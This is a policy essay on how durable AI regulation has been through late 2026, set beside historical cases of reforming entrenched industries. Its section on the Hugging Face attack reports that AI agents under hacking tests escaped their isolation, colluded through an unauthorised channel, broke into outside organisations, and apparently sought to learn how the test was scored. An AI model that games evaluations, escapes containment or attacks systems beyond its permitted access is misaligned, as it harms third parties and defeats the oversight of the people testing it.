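Biden's order required developers to report their training plans and safety test results for any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations (individual calculations by the chips). No known model had used that much computation at the time. Around the same time, the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. Trump's officials kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

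In an order of 2 June 2026, Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Officials can examine a model this way only if the company agrees. Biden's requirements were mandatory, but they mostly covered providing information. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), links Trump's order to the cybersecurity risks of new models, which had also changed attitudes in Congress.

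On 29 September Trump signed another order, directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) concludes that the order changes very little for now. But the order also called for a draft legal definition of the new term by late November, and if Congress adopted a definition, it could change which products existing laws cover.

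### State laws and the attempts to stop them

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a law on the largest models, a bill that would have made developers keep the ability to shut their models down. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses Biden's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 and added safety audits.

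The federal government has repeatedly tried to override, or pre-empt, such laws. A budget bill would have banned state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, proposed a statement that federal rules override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

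None of these measures was a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). At the end of November, both sides were still waiting for a court to rule.

But federal pressure can work without a court ruling. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company had both sued, but no judge had ruled yet. The governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have hastened the change.

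In February, the White House wrote to a senior Utah state senator calling an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the state Senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5% (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). He plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session.

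Congress came closest to a national rule with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. An earlier House draft that the two worked on together would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Fiefia's objection to such a suspension: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand.

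That change matters more for lock-in than the duties themselves. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. If Congress set a fifteen-day limit and barred stricter state rules, New York's deadline would lapse, and only Congress could shorten the federal limit if it proved too slow. If Congress allowed stricter state rules, New York would keep its 72-hour deadline and other states could copy it.

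The ceiling became less likely in November, when Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate for the Congress that meets in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Even so, the country has no national rules for AI yet, and Democrats can't pass them without some Republicans or Trump, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

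### The EU's timetable

CFG's researchers worried that the EU's AI Act would be hard to amend. The Commission proposed the main changes in November 2025, and the amending law, known as the Omnibus, took effect about eight months later, on 27 July 2026. The Act itself had taken more than three years.

The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns against treating the Omnibus as only a postponement. Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and lifts moved to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the delays to late technical standards and to governments' slowness in setting up the necessary authorities. The bans on practices such as social scoring, in force since February 2025, stayed in place, as did the duties on general-purpose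 models, which have applied since August 2025. Lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which began to apply on 2 December 2026 (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

The delay could have effects well beyond 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities face a stricter rule. A company that sells recruitment software in November 2027 could still sell the same design in 2032 without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor whose product arrives in January 2028 would have to meet them from the start. The delay therefore gives the older product a lasting advantage and its maker a reason not to redesign it. Few other 2026 decisions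 on AI rules have a built-in mechanism that makes them last.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days earlier (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

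### Chips for China

American rules on chip exports have changed more often than any other AI rules, but most changes have expanded them. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a progressive expansion since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden's officials issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce it, and in December they agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

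By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, as Lau and colleagues report. Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. In November, amid a scandal over suspected smuggling through an Nvidia customer in Singapore, the department moved the other way. It began to require a licence for chips going to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents out more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is 12 million units on the department's own scale. An H200 counts for roughly 15,800, so

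$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

Six months earlier the same department had approved the sale of more than a thousand times that many chips to China itself.

The November rule formally abolished most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on the export of model parameters (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). But it kept worldwide American controls on advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and it added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. One legal commentary calls the result *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (The Legal 500, 2026). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change again.

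Congress may soon make part of this policy harder to reverse by writing it into statute, which a president cannot repeal without Congress. In early December its leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The main one would block sales to China of the generation of chips after the H200. Eastland reports that the block would last at least eighteen months, while Lau and colleagues say it would be permanent. Still, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the defence bill in 2025.

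### Promises by companies

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on published plans and risk reports instead. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

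Anthropic's reasoning is easy to follow, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But dangerous models are likely to arrive when competition is close, and in that situation the new policy requires less of Anthropic than the old one did.

California's law had been in force for eight weeks but did not prevent the change. It requires a developer to publish and follow a framework, and leaves most of the content to the developer. The developer can also amend the framework if it publishes the new version and explains why.

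### The attack on Hugging Face

On 11–13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which investigated in August, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test would be scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, beginning in April. It reported a fourth case in September.

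The attack hardly changed the legislative timetable at first. The EU's postponement took effect eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and its enforcement powers began on the date set years earlier. The FRONTIER Act appeared within two weeks, but its sponsors' earlier draft dated from June. Disasters in other industries have often led to new rules, but usually not within a few weeks.

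Regulators who already had powers could act sooner. On 24 August the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent the models' providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the escapes. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources (cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο»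 OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*).

The FTC opened an investigation of several AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links the investigation to the wave of breaches, but Axios reported that it began before July, when OpenAI disclosed its role. The attack may have strengthened an existing inquiry.

The White House responded with a one-page voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX promised four layers of control:

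1. internal monitoring of models during training and use;
2. an internal team that checks the monitoring;
3. an independent outside auditor;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it provides no penalty for breaking it. Crowell & Moring compare it to the safety commitments Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in 2023. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

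The accord could gain some legal force without a new statute. If someone sues an AI company for negligence, a court has to decide what a reasonable company would have done, and the promises of the industry's largest firms are obvious evidence to consider. Arnold & Porter note that this could affect even companies that never signed the accord.

OpenAI's September appeal for mandatory national rules was a smaller change in its position than the headlines suggest. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, before the attack, OpenAI (2026) had asked Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. It also supported the California, New York and Illinois laws, and wanted a federal framework, once in place, to replace state laws on the same risks. Lehane's September appeal was more urgent and went further on state bills and on slowing development.

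The companies' conduct changed more than their written policies did. In February Anthropic dropped its general 2023 pledge to pause, but in August it said that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI also paused some training in August, paused more in September after another escape, and shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra. None of these decisions shows that a company would stop again if a rival was about to overtake it. But Anthropic's August announcement does show that the 2023 pledge was not the only thing that could make it pause.

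### Agreements between governments

At the end of September the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. They didn't agree on a name for the dialogue, which Washington called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An earlier official dialogue met only once, in Geneva in May 2024. The new one may do better, but it began weeks before Washington tightened its chip rules, and either government can stop attending.

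In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a yearly meeting of governments on AI and a panel of 40 scientists who report on its risks and opportunities. Neither can impose rules on a country or a company. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council in September 2026, but in late November the EU was still only considering a push for a global deal (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Public figures had asked for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, but they seem almost certain not to get one by then.

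### The record so far

| Rule | Date | Changed or kept by early December 2026 | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | October 2022 | Kept, with many revisions | 4 years so far |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | Dropped, February 2026 | 29 months |
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Revoked, January 2025 | under 15 months |
| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | Replaced, May 2026 | never took effect |
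| EU bans on certain practices | in force February 2025 | Kept and extended | 22 months so far |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | in force August 2025 | Kept, with fines possible since August 2026 | 16 months so far |
| EU duties on high-risk systems | due August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | not yet in force |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Abandoned, May 2025; formally removed, November 2026 | 4 months |
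| California's SB 53 | in force January 2026 | Kept | 11 months so far |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Amended; takes effect January 2027 | not yet in force |
| Trump's order against state AI laws | December 2025 | Kept, still untested in court | 12 months so far |
| Permission to sell H200 chips to China | December 2025 | Kept on paper; Nvidia has stopped shipments | under a year |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 2026 | Kept | under a year |
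| Voluntary testing before release | June 2026 | Kept | 6 months so far |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Kept; first deadlines 31 December | 2 months so far |
| US–China dialogue | September 2026 | Too early to tell | 2 months so far |
| Chip rule on remote access | November 2026 | Kept; open for comment | weeks |

Both of the rules from 2023 are no longer in place. Colorado scrapped its 2024 law before it took effect, and the EU has postponed a large part of its 2024 law. Most of the rules that look secure are less than two years old. California's law has been in force for eleven months, but Biden's 2023 order was also intact at that age.

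### Does frequent reversal mean that nothing is locked in?

This record suggests that the text of AI rules is easy to change. Trump revoked Biden's order with a signature, and officials abandoned a worldwide licensing system after four months. Even the EU, where the Parliament and national governments both had to agree, rewrote a major law in under a year. People who feared in 2023 that early rules would bind everyone for a generation have so far been wrong about most of them.

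However, a rule may be easier to change in one direction than in the other. Until the autumn of 2026, most changes outside chip policy made duties lighter, later or voluntary. Biden's reporting duty disappeared, Colorado weakened its law, the EU delayed its high-risk duties and Anthropic withdrew a promise. If companies can usually get rules loosened while their critics rarely get them tightened, the rules will keep changing but the companies will keep their advantage. One would expect this from Pierson's argument about power in politics.

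Events that autumn are some evidence against such a fixed advantage. The EU's new ban took effect, voters elected a Congress more interested in oversight, and the House's main bill changed in favour of stricter state laws. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But this had not yet led Democrats to pass a statute, and an exit poll can't show what the result would have been without the issue.

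### A template that keeps coming back

On the other reading, the details change but the method of regulation stays the same. Under this method, a company writes its own safety plan, discloses parts of it, reports incidents and hires an outside reviewer to check its work. The strictest duties apply above a compute threshold.

| Rule or bill | Company writes a safety plan | Reports to government | Compute threshold | Outside checks |
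|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | no | yes | $10^{26}$ | no |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | yes | yes | $10^{25}$ | yes |
| California's SB 53 | yes | yes | $10^{26}$ | not required |
| Utah's bill (failed) | yes | yes | $10^{26}$ | not central |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | yes | yes | $10^{26}$ | yes |
| White House accord | partly | no | none | yes |

Some ideas have outlasted the rules that introduced them. Trump revoked Biden's order, for example, but legislators in California, Utah and Washington all copied its $10^{26}$ threshold. Safety plans began as voluntary company documents. After Anthropic published its policy in 2023, sixteen companies promised similar plans at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The EU then put such plans into its code of practice, and California made them compulsory. In June 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to build on the "emerging consensus" in state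 laws. This amounted to asking for a national rule on safety plans, which OpenAI and its competitors already produced.

A legislator who copies an existing AI law saves months of drafting, and companies object less because they already comply. Each copy also makes the next one easier to defend. A state that wanted to require a licence for every large model would have to design the system, hire experts and face the industry's full opposition.

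But a template can also persist without lock-in, because the reasons for it persist. Governments still know much less about the newest models than the companies do, and a unit of 36 people can't write detailed safety rules for every laboratory. Even legislators starting afresh in December 2026 might ask the companies for plans and reports. Telling the two explanations apart would require seeing whether the template survives after governments acquire the expertise to do without it, which they haven't yet done.

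The threshold is also subject to drift. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that required $10^{26}$ operations in 2023 would require, in 2026,

$$10^{26} \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^3 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{24}$$

which is below even the EU's lower line. The leading companies' models are now far larger than in 2023, so the law covers more of them, but a smaller developer could build something as capable as the models that worried Biden's advisers without owing anyone a report. The Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament.

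Outside checks are changing too. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, and the auditor has a reason to be lenient to keep the contract. In October 2026 California passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. If the state eventually refuses to recognise weak auditors, companies will lose an important part of their control over the check, even though the template will look the same.

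Governments have also acted outside the template of company-written plans when they wanted to stop something. The US government used export controls against one of Anthropic's models, by Leicht's account, and California is suing OpenAI. Both actions rely on powers that predate frontier safety laws. The popularity of these plans therefore hasn't prevented governments from acting more forcefully, though it may have slowed them in building a regular system for doing so.

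### Do the first institutions shape the later ones?

Charlotte Stix, a scholar of technology policy, predicted in *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) that the first public bodies for AI would matter more than later ones. She argues that AI is hard to forecast, so governments can't know which rules they will need in twenty years or design the right body in advance. When something unexpected happens, they tend to use the bodies and legal texts they already have, because that is quicker than creating new ones. Those bodies are difficult to change, so their original purpose, membership and staff either help or hinder whatever governments try later. Deciding not to create a body also has lasting effects.

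Europe fits this argument well. Stix thought a European AI Agency was likely within ten years. The EU instead created the AI Office inside the Commission in 2024, and the office could use its legal powers to question the companies within weeks of the summer's incidents. But early decisions also limit the office. Legislators settled the wording of the AI Act years before 700 agents attacked a website. The Act contains exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during companies' internal tests. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might treat the escapes as failures to assess risk during that research, but its case would be simpler if legislators had planned for models that cause damage before release.

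In the United States the first institution has survived, but others have often taken over the important work. CAISI still exists under its new name, and OpenAI wants it to become the main federal body for frontier safety. But according to Leicht, Trump's June order gave a central role to the National Security Agency. In October Trump created a new Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence. The Commerce Department's export bureau issued the November chip rule, but according to its own announcement (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Stix cites scholars who think it can be easier to add a body than to change one. If presidents can add one whenever an existing body doesn't suit them, the first body constrains them much less than her argument implies.

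Her claim may hold better for bodies whose powers are set in statute than for those that a president or minister can bypass. This is only a guess, because there is just one clear case on each side and barely three years of history.

Some founding decisions will also come after 2026. Uuk reports that the EU's advisory forum on the AI Act adopted its rules of procedure only on 16 November, at its second meeting. The Super Intelligence Force must report around the beginning of February 2027, and its head may allow the companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The organisation's founders would have to decide who sits on its board, whether it can punish a member, and whether a company outside the original six can join on equal terms. Those choices would be easy to influence before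 the organisation opened and probably much harder afterwards, when its members would have voting rights they wanted to keep.

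## How have entrenched industries been brought under new rules?

Governments have rewritten AI rules repeatedly, but the leading companies have mostly kept their position. If these companies become as entrenched as the old telephone monopoly, a government might still be able to impose rules they don't want decades later. American governments have done this with several industries that seemed too powerful to change, but have failed with others.

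### The telephone monopoly

In 1974 the Bell System, which American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) controlled, was the largest private company in the United States, with a million employees. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) puts Bell's share at more than 85% of local telephone service, 85% of long-distance service and 82% of the equipment market. Bell's power came from its local network, because rivals could build long-distance lines but needed that network to reach people's homes.

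The government had already tried to split AT&T. It sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric, which made Bell's equipment, but settled in 1956 with AT&T still whole. Under the settlement, AT&T had to license its patents and stay out of unregulated businesses such as computing. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that customers could attach other firms' telephones to the network, and AT&T responded by requiring them to use a "protective" connecting device from the local Bell company. *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture* (Gilroy, 1984) reports that competing long-distance companies still had only about 8% of long-distance revenue just before the break-up.

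Rivals' complaints led the Justice Department to sue AT&T again in November 1974. According to the website History of Computer Communications, AT&T planned to contest the suit's legality, delay it and seek help from Congress. The first judge asked the FCC whether the court had jurisdiction, and the FCC answered on the last day of 1975. The trial didn't begin until 1981. William Baxter, the official in charge, resisted pressure from the Defense Department and the rest of the Reagan administration to settle. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local companies, and it did so on 1 January 1984, nine years after the second suit and 35 after the first.

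The separated local companies had little reason to favour Western Electric, and its share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that patents in telephone technology rose by 19% relative to similar fields, with an uncertainty range of 7% to 31%. Bell's own patents fell by about a quarter, but its most important inventions did not become rarer. Patents are a rough measure of invention, but the result suggests that the country had for years missed out on inventions that the break-up could not recover.

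The new structure didn't last either. By the end of 2006, one of the seven regional companies had bought three others and AT&T itself, and had taken AT&T's name. By then customers could turn to mobile phones and cable companies instead, so the reunited company was less powerful than the old one.

### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled hairspray and filled insulating foam. In the mid-1970s DuPont owned over half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. When two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, DuPont asked for a delay of two or three years to study the matter. A spokesman said that the industries involved contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans.

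The United States soon restricted CFCs in spray cans, where consumers had already begun to reject them, but further action stalled. New reports lowered the estimate of expected ozone loss from as much as 16% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were either toxic or too expensive to sell while CFCs were still available, and the company stopped funding the research.

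In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The public was alarmed, but Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that the commercial interests of DuPont, which made ozone-depleting chemicals called CFCs, mattered too. CFCs were no longer very profitable. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors could make them, but nobody would pay that price unless governments restricted CFCs. The company came out in favour of international limits in September 1986. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. They signed it thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs, but little more than two years after the hole was reported. In 1992 they agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996.

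Governments moved to restrict CFCs before substitutes were ready. When DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, replacements for key uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The prospect of a ban gave companies a reason to finish developing them. Regulators who are told that a product has no alternative should therefore ask whether anyone would make money by developing one.

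The treaty could not remove the CFCs already in the air. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but it could have been one or two million square miles larger if these chemicals had not declined, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The World Meteorological Organization expects recovery over Antarctica around 2066 (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). Negotiators also exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because they expected this use to decline. It instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and may delay recovery by about seven years, according to a study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

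### Banks after 1929 and reactors after 1979

The United States had about 25,000 banks in 1929, and the largest also sold shares and bonds to the public. The stock-market crash that autumn did not immediately change the law. About 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and a Senate inquiry found that the head of one of the biggest banks had paid no income tax for 1929. In 1933 and 1934 Congress made companies disclose their finances when they sold shares, separated ordinary banking from investment banking, insured deposits and created the Securities and Exchange Commission. J.P. Morgan, the most powerful bank in the country, kept its deposit business, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley.

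Most of these changes came within five years of the crash, partly because politicians had old proposals ready. Members of Congress had introduced about 150 bills for deposit insurance since 1886. But the new laws could not restore the savings and jobs people had already lost. Deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission survive today, but Congress repealed the main part of the separation between commercial and investment banking in 1999.

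Nuclear power changed faster. Reactors produced about an eighth of American electricity when one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Within about two months the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had ordered reactors of the same make shut down until their operators had made changes. It could do this because every reactor already needed a licence from the commission. By the end of 1980 the commission had imposed new requirements for training, control rooms and evacuation plans, and the industry had founded its own inspection body.

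The evacuation rule had large effects. On Long Island, the county refused to help plan an evacuation, and a finished plant that cost around $6 billion never went into commercial operation. However, the industry was in trouble before the accident. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, largely because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Three Mile Island is therefore better evidence that a regulator can quickly change how existing plants operate than that it can overcome a thriving industry. The new rules also could not undo the decisions to build the plants, whose radioactive waste still has no permanent disposal site.

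### Early choices that held

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. This gave companies a reason not to moderate. Two members of Congress responded with what became Section 230 of a 1996 law, which generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. A year later a federal appeals court read it broadly, protecting America Online even though a man had told the company that someone was posting cruel hoaxes that included his phone number.

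The companies that grew under Section 230 became some of the richest in the world, and Presidents Trump and Biden both called for its repeal. In 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill partly because it left Section 230 in place, and Congress overrode the veto. The main direct exception, added in 2018, concerns sex trafficking. The companies may not be the only reason the rule survived. Republicans tended to complain that websites removed too much and Democrats that they removed too little, so the majority that opposed Section 230 never agreed on what should replace it. The EU, facing many of the same companies, imposed new duties on them in 2022.

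The rule, which doesn't cover copyright claims, still affects new technology. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, cite a study in which American platforms removed fake AI images reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations. Congress dealt with part of this problem in 2025 by requiring websites to remove intimate images posted without consent. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, Congress added a layer and left the old rule in place.

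Some of the internet's technical choices have been just as durable. Its original addressing system allows about 4.3 billion ($2^{32}$) addresses. Engineers published a replacement in the 1990s, but only about half of Google's users now connect to Google through it. A network that switches still has to communicate with those that haven't, so it has to pay to run both systems.

In *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000), the economist Gregory Unruh argued that fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions around them support each other in what he called a techno-institutional complex. Governments tax fuel to build roads. Better roads encourage people to buy cars and live further from work, which raises fuel sales and pays for more roads. Universities train engineers for the car industry, banks prefer to lend to familiar businesses, and workers and suppliers vote to protect their jobs. A better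 engine alone would not break this cycle, because the roads, loans and suburbs would still suit the old one.

When governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, fossil fuels supplied more than four-fifths of the world's energy, and they still supply about four-fifths. But parts of the system have changed quickly. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal plant in 2024, after taxing carbon and subsidising wind power. Britain had gas plants to fall back on, and replacing a power station did not require millions of households to buy anything new.

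### What separates the two groups

Four conditions seem to make late reform easier: substitutes, few producers, visible harm and a state able to act.

| Case | Substitutes | Few producers | Visible harm | State able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | yes | yes | mostly to rivals | yes |
| CFCs | known but expensive | yes | yes, from 1985 | yes |
| Banking | partly | no | yes | new agencies needed |
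| Nuclear power | yes | fairly few | yes | yes |
| Section 230 | other liability rules | many at first, few now | disputed | powers but no agreement |
| Fossil fuels | poor until recently | no | slow and spread out | divided |
| AI | mixed | yes at the frontier | some | strong powers, weak expertise |

None of the four conditions explains every result. The U.S. government broke up AT&T although the company had caused no disaster, and Congress reformed banking although there were thousands of banks. The same government left Section 230 largely unchanged. With six cases and four conditions, almost any pattern would be easy to find, so the table is more useful as a list of questions about AI than as a forecast.

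AI customers can choose from several suppliers and open-weight models, so a government could restrict one company without cutting hospitals off from AI. Restricting the whole technology would be harder if firms had dismissed the people who knew how to work without it. For dangerous uses, the relevant substitute is a safer way to get the same benefit, and nobody yet knows how much capability would be lost by switching to it.

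The clearest advantage for AI regulators is that the industry is concentrated. The United States and China hold over 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, according to Nagar and Eaves, and only a few companies build the leading models. A French minister told Time that CFC producers were "a small club of countries", and the same is true of frontier AI. But a country outside that group has much less power over the producers. And once a developer publishes an open-weight model, regulators may suddenly have many more people to watch.

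Some harms from AI are easy to understand and attribute, as when AI agents broke into companies' systems. Effects on jobs or on people's judgement are slower and have other possible causes, which makes them more like climate change than a nuclear meltdown.

Governments can inspect or close a data centre, but they often don't know what the models inside can do. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, attributes this to who built the technology. The American government funded and designed the internet's foundations, so it kept some influence over them after companies moved in, whereas private companies built AI's foundations. Section 230 suggests that this early role helps less than Kim implies, because the government still could not agree on a new liability rule for the internet. Kim's other example, genetically modified crops, is more encouraging. In the 1990s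 governments decided which of these crops could enter the food supply and who had to prove that they were safe, even though governments did not own the laboratories.

Maxwell and Briscoe's account of DuPont suggests a fifth condition, that some powerful company stands to gain from the new rules. AT&T's rivals wanted access to its network, and DuPont wanted buyers for its new chemicals, but oil producers had no comparable reason to want a carbon tax. An AI company with good safeguards might welcome a rule that its competitors would find expensive to meet.

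### The cases that people remember

These cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that AT&T is the only monopolist American courts have broken up under the main anti-monopoly provision in the last hundred years. On the day AT&T settled, Baxter dropped a similar case against IBM after thirteen years of litigation. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but an appeals court reversed the order a year later. Someone who studied only AT&T would learn how a break-up works but could badly overestimate how often break-ups happen.

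The failures are a selected sample too. Writers choose Section 230 and fossil fuels because they are large and persistent, while many industries that accepted new safety rules with little resistance never became examples. Estimating the chances of reform would require a list of entrenched industries chosen without regard to what happened to them. The cases here show that late reform is possible, sometimes at great cost, but not that it is likely.

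### Waiting for a crisis

Except for AT&T, the successful cases all involved a shock. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress on global AI rules may become feasible only after a crisis. The United States and China put national advantage first, smaller powers want access to the technology, and regulators have far less money than companies. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for two years. At the rate planned for 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together spend that much on property and equipment in under two hours.

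Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments strengthened capital rules for banks and created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate their efforts. All the major economies had suffered, experts broadly understood how the panic spread, and central banks already had the powers to respond. In 2017 the WannaCry attack locked over 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its cyber defences, but few international rules followed, because no institution had the authority to make them. COVID-19 killed millions of people but led to few lasting international rules or institutions. Countries disputed its origins and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers.

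So even in a study that makes the case for crisis-driven reform, only one of three crises led to strong new international rules. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises guarantee nothing, and they want governments to prepare:

- Diplomats would draft treaties in advance, including agreed red lines, with parts that they could adapt to the crisis.
- AI safety institutes would receive formal emergency roles, and governments would decide beforehand what events trigger extra powers and how courts and parliaments would check them.
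- Companies would build ways to shut models down and would share information with governments.
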